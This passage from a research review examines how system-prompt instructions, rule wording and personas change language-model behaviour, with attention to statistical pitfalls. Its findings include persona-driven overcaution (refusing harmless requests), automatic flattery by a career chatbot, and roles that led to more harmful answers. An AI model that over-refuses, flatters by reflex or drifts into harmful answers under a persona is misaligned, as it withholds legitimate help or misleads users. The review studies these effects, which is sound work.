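They found four factors that reduced sensitivity: fine-tuning on instructions, larger model size, a dense architecture (one that uses all its parameters for every token) and worked examples in the prompt. For most models, the first worked example produced the largest drop.

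The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Hua and colleagues measured whether graded accuracy changes, while Qin and colleagues measured how the words in a question combine to produce one token's probability. That combination can change a great deal without changing the answer. The interaction score also weights relative changes equally, so a reversal in a modest interaction counts as much as a reversal in a large one. It also depends on the probability of a single expected token, which is close to the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticize. But models with higher interaction scores did give less consistent answers across templates, so the score reflects more than a scoring problem.

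The findings also partly agree, since all seven models in *Flaw or Artifact?* were tuned to follow instructions, and Qin and colleagues found that such tuning reduces sensitivity. I think the evidence shows that poor grading greatly exaggerated the effect of rewording on average scores, but rewording still changes many individual answers, so "artifact" is too broad a description.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a possible mechanism for this sensitivity. In open models with up to 4 billion parameters, the internal representations of two prompts with the same meaning moved further apart from layer to layer. Forcing the representations to match at one layer reduced the sensitivity.

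Testing several paraphrases of a clause can guard against wording effects. A test of one wording of the `# @tracked` rule on Claude Sonnet 5 could have suggested that the rule was nearly useless or fairly effective, depending on the wording. The analysis should treat each paraphrase as one sample of the possible wordings, however many runs it gets. It also helps to reword other lines without changing their meaning. If that moves the score by 3 points, a 3-point change after a deletion is weak evidence that the deleted content mattered.

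### Controlling for length

Adding an instruction makes a prompt longer, so a study needs to check whether length alone changes the score. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, did this with Qwen3-4B on a benchmark of conversations that require several rounds of tool use. One control simply repeated the default system prompt, which made it about as long as their improved version:

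| System prompt | Average input tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 228 | 22.9 |
| Default, repeated | 452 | 23.6 |
| Two added instructions | 302 | 36.0 |
| Four added instructions | 448 | 37.5 |

Each score comes from one run, and results on this benchmark can vary by up to about 3 points between random seeds. The 0.7-point gain from repeating the prompt and the 1.5-point difference between two and four added instructions could therefore be noise. The gain of 13 points or more over the default is much too large to be noise. Averages over several seeds also show a large gain, from 22.7 for the default to 37.2 for the full version.

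This rules out length as the explanation, but not the format of the tool calls. The default prompt asks for calls in square brackets and forbids any other text, while the full version asks for JSON and allows a written summary. Some of the gain may come from these differences. A cleaner test would add the four instructions and change nothing else.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Many clauses concern qualities such as warmth or helpfulness that simple rules can't grade, so researchers often use a model judge. A judge's sensitivity is the share of replies with the behavior that it marks correctly, and its specificity is the share of replies without the behavior that it marks correctly. Together they determine the measured rate:

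**measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

If the judge is equally accurate for both versions of the prompt, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, a real fall of 3 points, from 80% to 77%, is measured as 2.1 points. Detecting it then takes about 6,700 runs per version instead of 2,900.

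*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for the judge's errors by estimating its sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have also labelled. It then uses these to estimate the true rate, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the labelled sample.

A more serious problem arises if the clause changes the judge's accuracy. Suppose a clause asking for warmth makes wrong answers sound more convincing, so the judge's specificity falls from 90% to 80%. If half of the answers are correct either way and sensitivity stays at 90%, measured accuracy rises from 50% to 55% even though the answers are no more accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that researchers need to justify using one correction for two systems, and that even modest leftover bias can make the worse system appear better when the two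 are nearly tied. For an ablation, people should label replies from both versions of the prompt without knowing which version produced them.

Checking that the judge is consistent isn't enough, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time also looks consistent. When Kaplan had the same 600 replies scored twice, the labels matched 98.5% of the time, and the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise in comparisons, so more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a comparison if they stay the same, but by the formula above, unchanging errors can still shrink the measured effect.

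### Testing many lines at once

Suppose an editor tests 50 lines separately and none of them has an effect. At the 5% significance level, the editor should expect 2.5 false alarms. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 92%. In a leave-one-out design they aren't independent, because every comparison uses the same runs of the full prompt. If those runs score unusually high, many deletions will look harmful at once. To reduce this risk, the editor can run the full prompt more often than each shortened version.

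The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 50 lines must then pass at the 0.1% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But detecting a fall from 80% to 77% now takes about 6,400 runs per version, or 320,000 for the 50 deletions alone. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the lines it flags. Both methods are well established, and *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model evaluations, notes that every routine in it is decades old.

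Screening all the lines at the 5% level and retesting only the flagged ones on fresh inputs takes fewer runs. If none of the 50 lines had any effect, an average of about 0.1 would be flagged in both rounds.

The retest also gives a better estimate of the effect's size, because the largest results in a noisy screen tend to be overestimates. Kaplan chose to study self-interest because it was one of the two kinds of behavior that shifted most clearly in a preliminary run. Well-behaved answers fell by about 18 points in that run, but by 12 on new questions.

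### Inputs that hide an effect

If 98% of replies already satisfy a clause when it is not in the prompt, adding it can raise compliance by at most 2 percentage points. Harder inputs leave more room for improvement. A finer measure than pass or fail can also help, such as a graded scale or the probability of the desired answer.

Inputs that don't trigger a clause can also hide its effect. Suppose 10% of inputs trigger a clause, and deleting it lowers success on those from 80% to 50%. If success stays at 80% on the rest, the overall rate falls only to 77%. Detecting that drop takes about 2,900 randomly chosen inputs per version, but about 36 are enough if they all trigger the clause. Kaplan had this problem when an average over seven kinds of behavior didn't change, although two of them clearly had. An experimenter should write inputs that call for each clause and report the results for those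 inputs separately.

### Showing that an effect is small

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a clause has no effect. If 500 independent runs with the clause and 500 without it both give a success rate of 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −5 to +5 points. The clause could raise the success rate by 4 points, and a test of this size would probably miss it.

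An equivalence test checks whether the effect is smaller than a margin the editor chose in advance as too small to matter. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against a harmful effect of that size and one against a beneficial effect. When each uses the 5% level, the line passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. In this example the interval is about ±4.2 points, so the editor can rule out an effect of 5 points but not one of 3. To have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 3 points when the line does nothing, the editor needs about 3,000 runs per version.

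Even a tight bound applies only to the inputs and settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with the same model trained only on good advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their rates of well-behaved answers to questions about self-interest differed by only 1.2 points (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4). With reasoning off, the rates differed by 30 points.

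## Which kinds of instruction have the largest effects?

An instruction changes nothing if the model would behave the same way without it, so its effect depends heavily on the model's default behavior. Instructions also differ in how clearly they define compliance. These two factors explain more of the evidence than an instruction's topic does.

### Rules that restate a default

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that their prompts don't state. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements, some from prompts that developers had published, for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, and a script or a model judge checked the output against both the stated and the unstated ones. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini.

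Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which the models met it by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so stating it could add almost nothing. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in particular situations. It was 65.2% for requirements taken from developers' own prompts, so most of those clauses were redundant for these models.

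An instruction that is redundant for one version of a model may be needed for the next. When a newer version replaced an older one, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write skimmable text without being asked.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, separates rules that match a model's default behavior from rules that oppose it. The researchers ran tasks without a given rule on nine models, and labelled the rule as aligned with the default, against it or neutral when the results for at least five models agreed. This method labelled 287 of the 642 rules in their library, and most of the other labels came from the researchers' own judgment. They then gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules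 spread across the system prompt, project files and other places.

Overall compliance ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% across the 12 models. All of them did worse on rules that opposed their default behavior, where compliance ranged from 66.1% to 78.6% and was 5.8 points lower on average. That average understates the difference because the overall figure includes the opposing rules, which supplied just over half of the verdicts. Compliance was about 12 points lower on opposing rules than on aligned and neutral rules.

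The grading was not very reliable. A model judge took part in 87% of the verdicts, and a different judge agreed with it on only 62% of 116 verdicts. But the gap doesn't depend on the judge, since opposing rules scored 13.1 points below the overall rate in the verdicts that software alone could decide.

High compliance with a rule is poor evidence that the rule works if it tells the model to do what it already does by default. *Harness-IF* can't show how large each rule's effect is, because its labels record which way the model tends to behave by default, but not how often.

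An instruction's topic is a poor guide to its effect. In the same benchmark, compliance was 82.6% for limits on quantities and 76.0% for workflow rules, but only 70.9% for rules about the agent's output. Yet in the study by Yang, Shi and colleagues, format requirements were the ones models most often met unprompted. Compliance was 90.6% for preferences, compared with 76.0% for requirements and bans, and Huang and colleagues suggest that preferences often describe what agents already do.

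### Countable rules and rules about manner

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, the audit of a chatbot for career reflection, compares rules that set a countable target with rules that describe a manner. It covers 17,930 turns from the chatbot and its 185 users. GPT-4o ran under one system prompt in the first study and a rewritten one in the second. Two people labelled a sample of 200 turns, and the researchers used those labels to choose the models that labelled the rest.

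| Chatbot behavior | First prompt | Rate | Second prompt | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply of at most two sentences | Avoid long responses | 24% | Write one or two sentences | 72% |
| Gives advice | Offer suggestions | 20% | No mention | 8% |
| Praises or reassures | Do not overdo it | 84% | Do not do it automatically | 52% |
| Challenges the person | No mention | 1.1% | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% |

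The two studies used different prompts and different participants (students in one metropolitan area in the first, a national online sample in the second), so either could explain a difference between the columns. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and newer models may respond differently to the same rules.

In the second study, replies were capped at two sentences, and 92% stayed within three. The scripted ending appeared in 98% of sessions. The chatbot followed the rules about manner much less closely. It praised or reassured people in about half of its turns, or roughly a third excluding brief openers such as "Great". It hardly ever questioned what people said, and it never challenged 55% of participants during the whole program.

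The praise looked automatic, even if praise in half of all turns arguably doesn't break a rule against validating "everything". It followed 48% to 57% of messages whether the person was weighing options, describing a bad day or typing a few words, and it rose to 67% after someone committed to a plan.

The researchers conclude that the chatbot followed no rule about how to behave, but the rules may have changed its behavior without making it fully comply. Praise fell by 32 points between the studies as the wording became firmer. If the prompt caused most of that fall, the instruction had a substantial effect, though a lot of praise remained. The request for challenge is a better example of a behavioral rule with no effect, since the rate of challenges was about 1% with and without it. However, the human coders agreed poorly on what counted as a challenge, partly because there were so few.

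A model may also break a countable rule. The chatbot asked several questions at once despite the limit of one at a time, and only 7% of sessions in the first study reached the required 15 participant responses. Compliance with even the length cap fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn.

The audit recommends turning manner rules into checkable ones. For example, "do not be overly agreeable" could become a limit of one affirming clause per turn, with no praise in a turn that asks for a decision. The trial did not test these rewrites. They would at least make failures visible, whereas the missing challenges went unnoticed until the audit.

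An instruction that a model follows may also do harm. The scripts told the chatbot to get each person to settle on one goal, obstacle or step, and when people didn't choose, it almost always asked again. People who received more of these demands reported more career doubt at the end, even after the analysis accounted for their initial doubt (standardized coefficient 0.25, 95% interval 0.14 to 0.36). The amount of praise was not linked to doubt in this way. The demands may not have caused the doubt, since people who were already undecided would have received more of them.

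### Task wording, format and procedure

Other studies score parts of a prompt by their effect on task performance rather than compliance. A style instruction might change every reply as intended and still leave accuracy unchanged, or lower it.

Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic to Modular*, developed SAPO, a method that improves a prompt's role, context, task instructions and output format as separate segments. They then took the finished prompts for five datasets and undid one segment at a time. They deleted the role or the format entirely, but returned the task instructions or context to their original wording. The table gives the change in score, on a scale of 0 to 100:

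| Dataset | Role deleted | Format deleted | Task wording reverted | Context reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | +2.1 | −2.8 | −6.4 | 0.0 |
| Tweet classification | −7.4 | −8.4 | −3.9 | −1.6 |
| News summaries | −1.0 | −3.3 | −8.1 | +0.1 |
| Sentences from given words | −0.2 | −5.2 | −5.5 | −0.1 |
| Math word problems | −8.0 | +2.1 | −28.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | −2.9 | −3.5 | −10.4 | −0.3 |

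Task wording had the largest average effect, even though the researchers only reverted it rather than deleting it. Much of that lead comes from the math problems. Without them, the average loss is 6.0 points for task wording and 4.9 for format. On tweet classification, where scoring depends on particular labels, deleting the format instructions caused the largest loss.

Deleting a segment sometimes helped. Removing the role raised the score on reading questions by 2.1 points, and removing the format instructions raised the math score by the same amount. Kulin and colleagues give no error bars, so both gains could be noise. They tested only GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which are both old and fairly weak.

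*SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2026) searched for generally useful system prompts by combining sentences from a pool of 9,000, sorted into nine categories. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best prompts and then edits or recombines them. After 25 rounds on 42 benchmarks, the best prompts scored about 10% higher than an empty system prompt on three small open models from 2024. The gains were minimal on larger models.

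The search increasingly selected sentences that asked for step-by-step reasoning or gave a procedure, such as rephrasing the question before answering. It kept role lines such as "you are an AI assistant" less often than chance would predict, although they are common in default prompts.

*Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later used a similar collection of sentences but estimated the average effect of each category. The study tested 1,000 random prompts in five languages on three small models, using benchmarks of academic knowledge, mathematics and moral judgment. In its regression, lines about reasoning, emotion and imagined scenarios were associated with higher accuracy. Role, style and behavioral lines were associated with lower accuracy, sometimes because the model focused on the requested style at the expense of the question. Safety lines and compliments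 such as "You are smart and reliable" made no significant difference. These benchmarks don't measure whether a model avoids harm, so the result is only weak evidence about safety lines in general.

The two studies seem to conflict on behavioral lines, which the search favored but the regression estimated to be harmful. A likely explanation is that a search keeps the best sentences in a category, while a regression averages over good and bad ones. The studies also used different benchmarks. Either way, a category's average is weak evidence about a particular sentence in it.

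The effect of procedural rules can also depend on what else is in the prompt. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) added four rules in turn to a short prompt for writing code. The rules told the model to match the function's signature, handle invalid input, reason privately before writing, and cover edge cases. On GPT-OSS-20B without worked examples, none of the longer prompts produced significantly different results from the short one.

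In Java, adding three fixed examples to the short prompt cut the success rate from 40% to 14%, and then adding all four rules raised it to 30%. In Python, the rules still made no significant difference. Because each prompt kept all the earlier rules, and prompt length grew from 21 to 117 tokens as rules were added, the experiment can't show how much each rule would contribute alone.

### Threats, tips and politeness

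Prompt writers sometimes add "positive thinking" lines that might motivate a person. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) measured the effect of such lines in the system messages of older models. Trivial changes could shift scores greatly, but automatic optimization produced better prompts, and its gains carried over better to other tests.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs tested two popular tricks, offering the model a tip and threatening it, in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025). On average, neither had a meaningful effect on difficult academic benchmarks. Results on single questions could change a great deal, with improvements of up to 36% on some, according to Search Engine Journal, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit.

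In an earlier test, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that being polite sometimes improved performance and sometimes lowered it, as did constraining the form of the answer.

Large effects on single questions can average out to nearly zero, because gains and losses cancel, as they do when a prompt is reworded. Some of the largest effects are probably due to chance. The positive result for emotional lines in the multilingual regression came from small models and a much broader set of phrases, so it doesn't contradict the finding on tips and threats.

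### Bans, requirements and penalties

About 31% of the prompts that *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected from software contain at least one negative instruction, although these make up only 7% of all instructions. A common piece of advice is to replace them with positive ones. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested this by expressing one requirement in several ways. They asked models for answers of exactly N words, where N was 5, 8, 10 or 12, on 100 tasks with three runs each. These are the averages for 11 models:

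| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

The plain positive wording did well, but so did two negative ones. Further tests on nine of the models suggest that other features of the sentence matter too. The original positive wording scored 54.9%, a longer positive sentence 48.2%, and a positive sentence with the number at the end 36.7%. That last score was almost as low as the 33.8% that the worst wording in the table scored on these models.

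The effect of wording also varied with the task. When the rule was to use a keyword exactly once, compliance was 77.4% with positive wording, 55.3% with a ban and 44.3% with "avoid". For strict JSON output the order reversed, with 13.1% for positive wording, 16.1% for a ban and 20.6% for "avoid". Zhan and colleagues put the rules in the user's message and used no system prompt, so the size of these effects may differ for system prompt instructions.

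Their test also covers only part of the question, because "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" is a positive requirement phrased negatively. A typical ban, such as "do not give legal advice", leaves open what the model should do. In *Harness-IF*, coding agents broke bans and upper limits slightly less often (20.8%) than rules that required an action or set a minimum (23.8%), so there is no general sign that models ignore prohibitions.

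Telling the model what to do instead of the forbidden behavior can help. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tested ways to stop a persona from influencing unrelated choices. In 18 cases involving personas about risk or thrift, a prohibition alone contained the influence in 5, while an instruction that gave a default to follow contained it in 14.

The strength of the verb can matter far more than whether a rule is positive or negative. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) changed single words in a regulation, with 25 runs for each combination of wording and enforcement. Without enforcement, Grok complied every time when the rule used "expects", but 8% of the time with "recommends" and never with "encourages". Under the strongest enforcement, compliance rose to 100% with "recommends" and 92% with "encourages". GPT-OSS complied in every run with all seven verbs tested. Grok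 may have understood the rule, since "encourages" doesn't literally require anything.

The name of the penalty also affected compliance in some models. At a medium penalty, Gemini's compliance was 36 points lower with the word "charge" than with "fine", perhaps because a charge reads like a price for permission. A penalty adds a consequence but doesn't explain a rule's purpose, so these results don't show whether giving a reason for a rule makes a model more likely to follow it.

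## Does telling a model who it is change what it does?

A line like "You are Mara, the assistant of Northgate Library" doesn't require any particular behavior, so we can't count how often a model complies with it. Researchers have instead tested whether such lines affect the accuracy of the model's factual answers, how it writes and organizes its answers, and what it will say or do. A persona can change one of these without changing the others, so results for one don't reliably predict the rest.

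### Accuracy on factual questions

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles, from software engineer to mother, and found that none significantly improved accuracy over asking the question without a role. Most made no difference and some lowered accuracy. The tests used open-weight models from four families and 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects. Many prompting guides recommend opening with a role that suits the question, such as "You are a lawyer" for a legal one. Roles that matched a question's subject did do better than roles that didn't, but only by about 0.4 percentage points.

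Zheng and colleagues also calculated how accurate the models would be with the best persona for each question, chosen after seeing the results. This raised accuracy significantly, but it would do so even if personas had no systematic effect. Suppose a model always gets 55% of questions right and 35% wrong, and small changes in wording give it a 50% chance on each of the other 10%. Its accuracy is 60% with any persona or none. With 162 personas to choose from, though, the model will almost certainly answer each borderline question correctly under at least one of them, which raises its accuracy to 65%. Even five personas would raise it to 64.7%.

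To test personas fairly, researchers have to choose the persona before they see the answers. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, including a classifier trained to predict which roles would succeed on a question. Most of these methods barely beat choosing a role at random, and on the Qwen model they did worse.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, started from what a persona should do to accuracy, and turned this into three tests. An expert persona should do at least as well as no persona (expertise advantage). An irrelevant detail, such as a name, should make no difference (robustness). A relevant detail, such as the level of education, should move accuracy in the expected direction (fidelity). The first two are differences in score:

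**expertise advantage = score with the expert persona − score with no persona**

**robustness = lowest score with any irrelevant persona − score with no persona**

Fidelity is a rank correlation between the expected and actual order of the personas, so it is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are reversed.

The tests covered nine open-weight models and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The average gain was significant only when another model wrote a fairly specific persona for each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilization. Such a persona also names the question's topic, which may explain the gain better than the identity does. Relevant persona details had small effects. On average, each step up in education raised accuracy by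 0.7 points, and each step up in specialization raised it by 0.8.

Each irrelevant persona was a single line, such as "Your name is Fatima" or "Your favorite color is green". The robustness score differed significantly from zero on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the detail. It was usually negative, and the largest drops were almost 30 points.

These figures overstate the effect of a typical name, because the score uses the worst of twelve names or six colors. Picking the best persona after testing overstates the benefit in the same way. If names had no effect and wording noise gave each score a standard deviation of 1 point, the worst of twelve independent scores would still average 1.6 points below the baseline. But a regression that used all the personas also found significant losses for names and colors, so the selection can't explain the whole result. Telling the model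 to ignore irrelevant details reduced the losses on the two largest models, which have at least 70 billion parameters, but generally not on the smaller ones.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found a clearer loss from expert personas. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that a persona pushes the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts, which is plausible but unconfirmed. On two models trained on another model's reasoning, every persona improved answers in reasoning, coding and science, regardless of the persona's field. The extra text probably mattered more there than the identity, which fits the mixed results of deleting the role segment from optimized prompts.

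The Wharton group that tested tips and threats also tested expert roles and found that "expert personas don't improve factual accuracy", according to the subtitle of its 2025 report. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites that report among studies that found small and unpredictable effects.

The accuracy experiments described above used models from early 2025 or before. For newer models, the closest evidence comes from Ji and colleagues, who had models rate whether open-ended answers were correct. Adding a persona raised the ratings by 4.5 points for GPT-5.4 and lowered them by 4.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, whether the ratings rose or fell depended on which company's model was the judge, so we can't tell from them whether personas help current models get facts right.

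### How answers are written

An expert role has a more consistent effect on how an answer reads. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions, and a model judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities:

| System prompt | Expertise depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.39 |
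| One-line expert role | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| Role prompt chosen for each question | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.38 |

The average hardly changes because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity nearly cancel. The net effect depends on the type of question. The chosen role prompts scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) but lower on requests to explain a concept (4.32 against 4.44).

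Answers written with the chosen roles were also much longer, and a judge may mistake length for depth. Ji and colleagues adjusted for length and still found greater depth. They took tasks from real conversations in which users had included a role in their request, such as "as a data scientist", and compared the models' answers with and without the role. The role raised expert depth by 18 to 20% of the scale on four Qwen3.5 models and by 7.7% on GPT-5.4, but made almost no difference on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

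The role also made the models worse at following other instructions. Each task came with rules that software could check, such as a word count or a required keyword. The share of answers that satisfied every rule fell by 17 to 30 points on all eight models, and the drop remained after adjusting for length. Compliance fell most for rules about the answer's content and less for rules about its outer structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance fell by 17 points, and its answers gained no depth.

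That is a surprisingly large loss for a few added words, but a study of fictional characters also found one. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) put eight characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in the system prompts of seven models. With a character, the models were generally less accurate on a benchmark that tests whether they follow precise formatting and wording rules. In conversations of more than 100 rounds, their answers to a personality questionnaire also drifted from the character's traits toward those of the model with no persona.

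A description can change an answer's structure without changing the advice in it. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) tested this with system prompts that described the user instead of the model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 24 questions in three conditions: with no system prompt, with a profile of a neurodivergent user (for example, someone with ADHD or autism), and with the profile plus four directives. The directives asked for structured output, small steps and a brief acknowledgement before any advice, and ruled out advice to "mask", or hide one's traits to seem normal. Two model judges scored masking advice from 0 to 4.

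| Measure | Change with profile alone | Change with profile and directives | Added by directives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | +38.8 | +83.8 | +45.0 |
| Headings per answer | +1.57 | +2.24 | +0.67 |
| Words per numbered step | +6.0 | +12.6 | +6.6 |
| Masking advice, Claude | +0.02 | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Masking advice, GPT-5 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.26 |

The profile alone accounts for 70% of the increase in headings and a little under half of the increase in length. Even this isn't purely an effect of identity, since the profiles also stated which format and level of detail the user preferred. On masking advice, the profile did practically nothing. The score fell by 44% on Claude and 36% on GPT-5 once the directives were present. (Another passage of the paper gives slightly lower scores with the directives, which would make the falls larger.)

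The four directives always appeared together, so the experiment can't prove that the rule against masking caused the fall. That rule is still the most likely cause, because the fall was largest on questions about how to act more normal. A developer who wants a model to avoid a particular kind of advice should say so rather than expect the model to infer it from a description of the user.

### Refusals

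Depending on the persona, telling a model who it is can make it refuse more or fewer requests. Hu and colleagues wrote a "Safety Monitor" persona whose long version raised refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. A minimal version raised them by 8.9 points. A safety monitor's job includes refusing such requests, so this persona is close to a safety rule. It had no effect on the two models trained on another model's reasoning, which refused none of the requests with or without it. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of safety examples in that training, and argue that a persona can only amplify behavior a model has already learned.

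At the start of a conversation, models playing fictional characters were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than the same models with no persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a test that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to "kill" a Python script. The models playing characters answered more of the harmful requests but also refused more of the harmless ones. Testing only harmful requests would not have shown this. As the conversations continued, refusals of harmful requests rose toward the level of the model with no persona.

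A persona can also make a model less likely to refuse to take part in an experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) repeated classic psychology experiments on language models, including a task about favoritism between groups. In that task, each of two personas sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. Both personas included personality traits, so the result doesn't show whether any identity would have been enough. Testing a persona with only a name could help answer that.

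Differences in refusals can also distort the other results of such an experiment. If a model declines half of the questions without a persona but answers nearly all of them with one, the two sets of answers cover different questions. An apparent difference in favoritism could then come from which questions the model answered.

The pattern extends beyond a few personas. In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), refusal rates varied with the persona, the prompt template and the social group the question was about. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared 275 roles by how far they moved a model's internal activity away from its default assistant character. Roles further from the default tended to lead to more harmful answers later in the conversation, but the correlation was only moderate. For example, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the default, but the demon role led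 to more harmful answers.

### Political answers

Researchers often measure political leanings with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places answers on an economic and a social axis. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that personas changed the positions of all the open-weight models tested, and that larger models covered a wider range of positions. When the prompt described a left-libertarian, every model with at least 70 billion parameters moved toward the intended position, but three of the four models with 7 to 8 billion moved to the right on the economic axis.

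In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), detailed persona descriptions typically moved larger models further from their default political position than short labels did. One prompt template was also associated with a shift in the same direction on the social axis for all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. A reminder that the model was taking a political test moved most runs slightly toward the center.

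A persona doesn't always override a model's default leaning. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) gave models the personas of individual politicians and asked how each politician would vote. The predictions still leaned center-left. The models were easier to steer when they wrote an open answer before choosing an option, so a test that allows only multiple-choice answers may underestimate a persona's effect.

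It is debatable whether these effects are changes in values. A model told to be a conservative politician may simply be predicting what such a person would say, which is what the prompt asks for. Changes in choices that the persona doesn't cover would be stronger evidence. The containment tests described earlier found such changes, with personas about risk or thrift influencing unrelated decisions.

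### Removing a character file

Questionnaires also can't show what an agent will do when nobody asks it anything. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues let agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 control a body on a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. A file called SOUL.md told each agent that it was curious, got bored easily and loved exploring. The 13 agents in the main experiment stacked blocks into towers, drew patterns on the ground, tested the island's physics and invented their own versions of sports.

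To test whether SOUL.md caused all this activity, the researchers ran five more agents without the file. They also cut their additions to the system prompt, which had told the agent that it was "a being living in your world", leaving only the location of its workspace and a way to reach the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The curiosity lines may have been redundant for this model, which explored without them.

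Five runs can rule out only very large effects. Eight of the 13 main agents (62%) recorded climbing the Spire, the island's highest point. If only one of the five agents without SOUL.md (20%) had done so, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29, Fisher's exact test). Even if an activity never appeared in five runs, its true rate could be as high as 45% (one-sided 95% bound).

The experiment removed the file and most of the added system prompt together, so it can't separate their effects. The memory files also kept their original templates, which still contained instructions for recording events and techniques. An agent may have taken those instructions as a reason to look for something to record.

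Changing the model made a more visible difference. Five GPT-5.5 agents and five Kimi K2.6 agents had the full SOUL.md, yet they took up a much narrower range of activities, and only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. These agents also ran in different coding tools, so the model may not be the only cause.

SOUL.md also included instructions to have strong opinions and permission to joke and swear. Cloos and colleagues compared what the agents did with and without the file, but not how they wrote, so those lines could have changed the tone of every transcript without affecting the result.

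## Do safety instructions improve a model's judgment or only its willingness to refuse?

Hu and colleagues' "Safety Monitor" persona made a model refuse more harmful requests, but that result alone doesn't show whether the model became better at recognizing harm or just refused more requests of every kind.

The distinction matters most when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a clause raises refusals of harmful requests from 80% to 90%, and refusals of safe ones from 10% to 20%. If 1% of requests are harmful, then in every 1,000 requests the model refuses one more harmful request and 99 more safe ones.

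### Separating judgment from caution

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions such as identifying a suspect, separates the two possibilities. It needs the hit rate H, which here is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false alarm rate FA, the share of safe requests that it refuses. From these it calculates discriminability, d′, and the response criterion, c:

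**d′ = z(H) − z(FA)**

**c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2**

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28.

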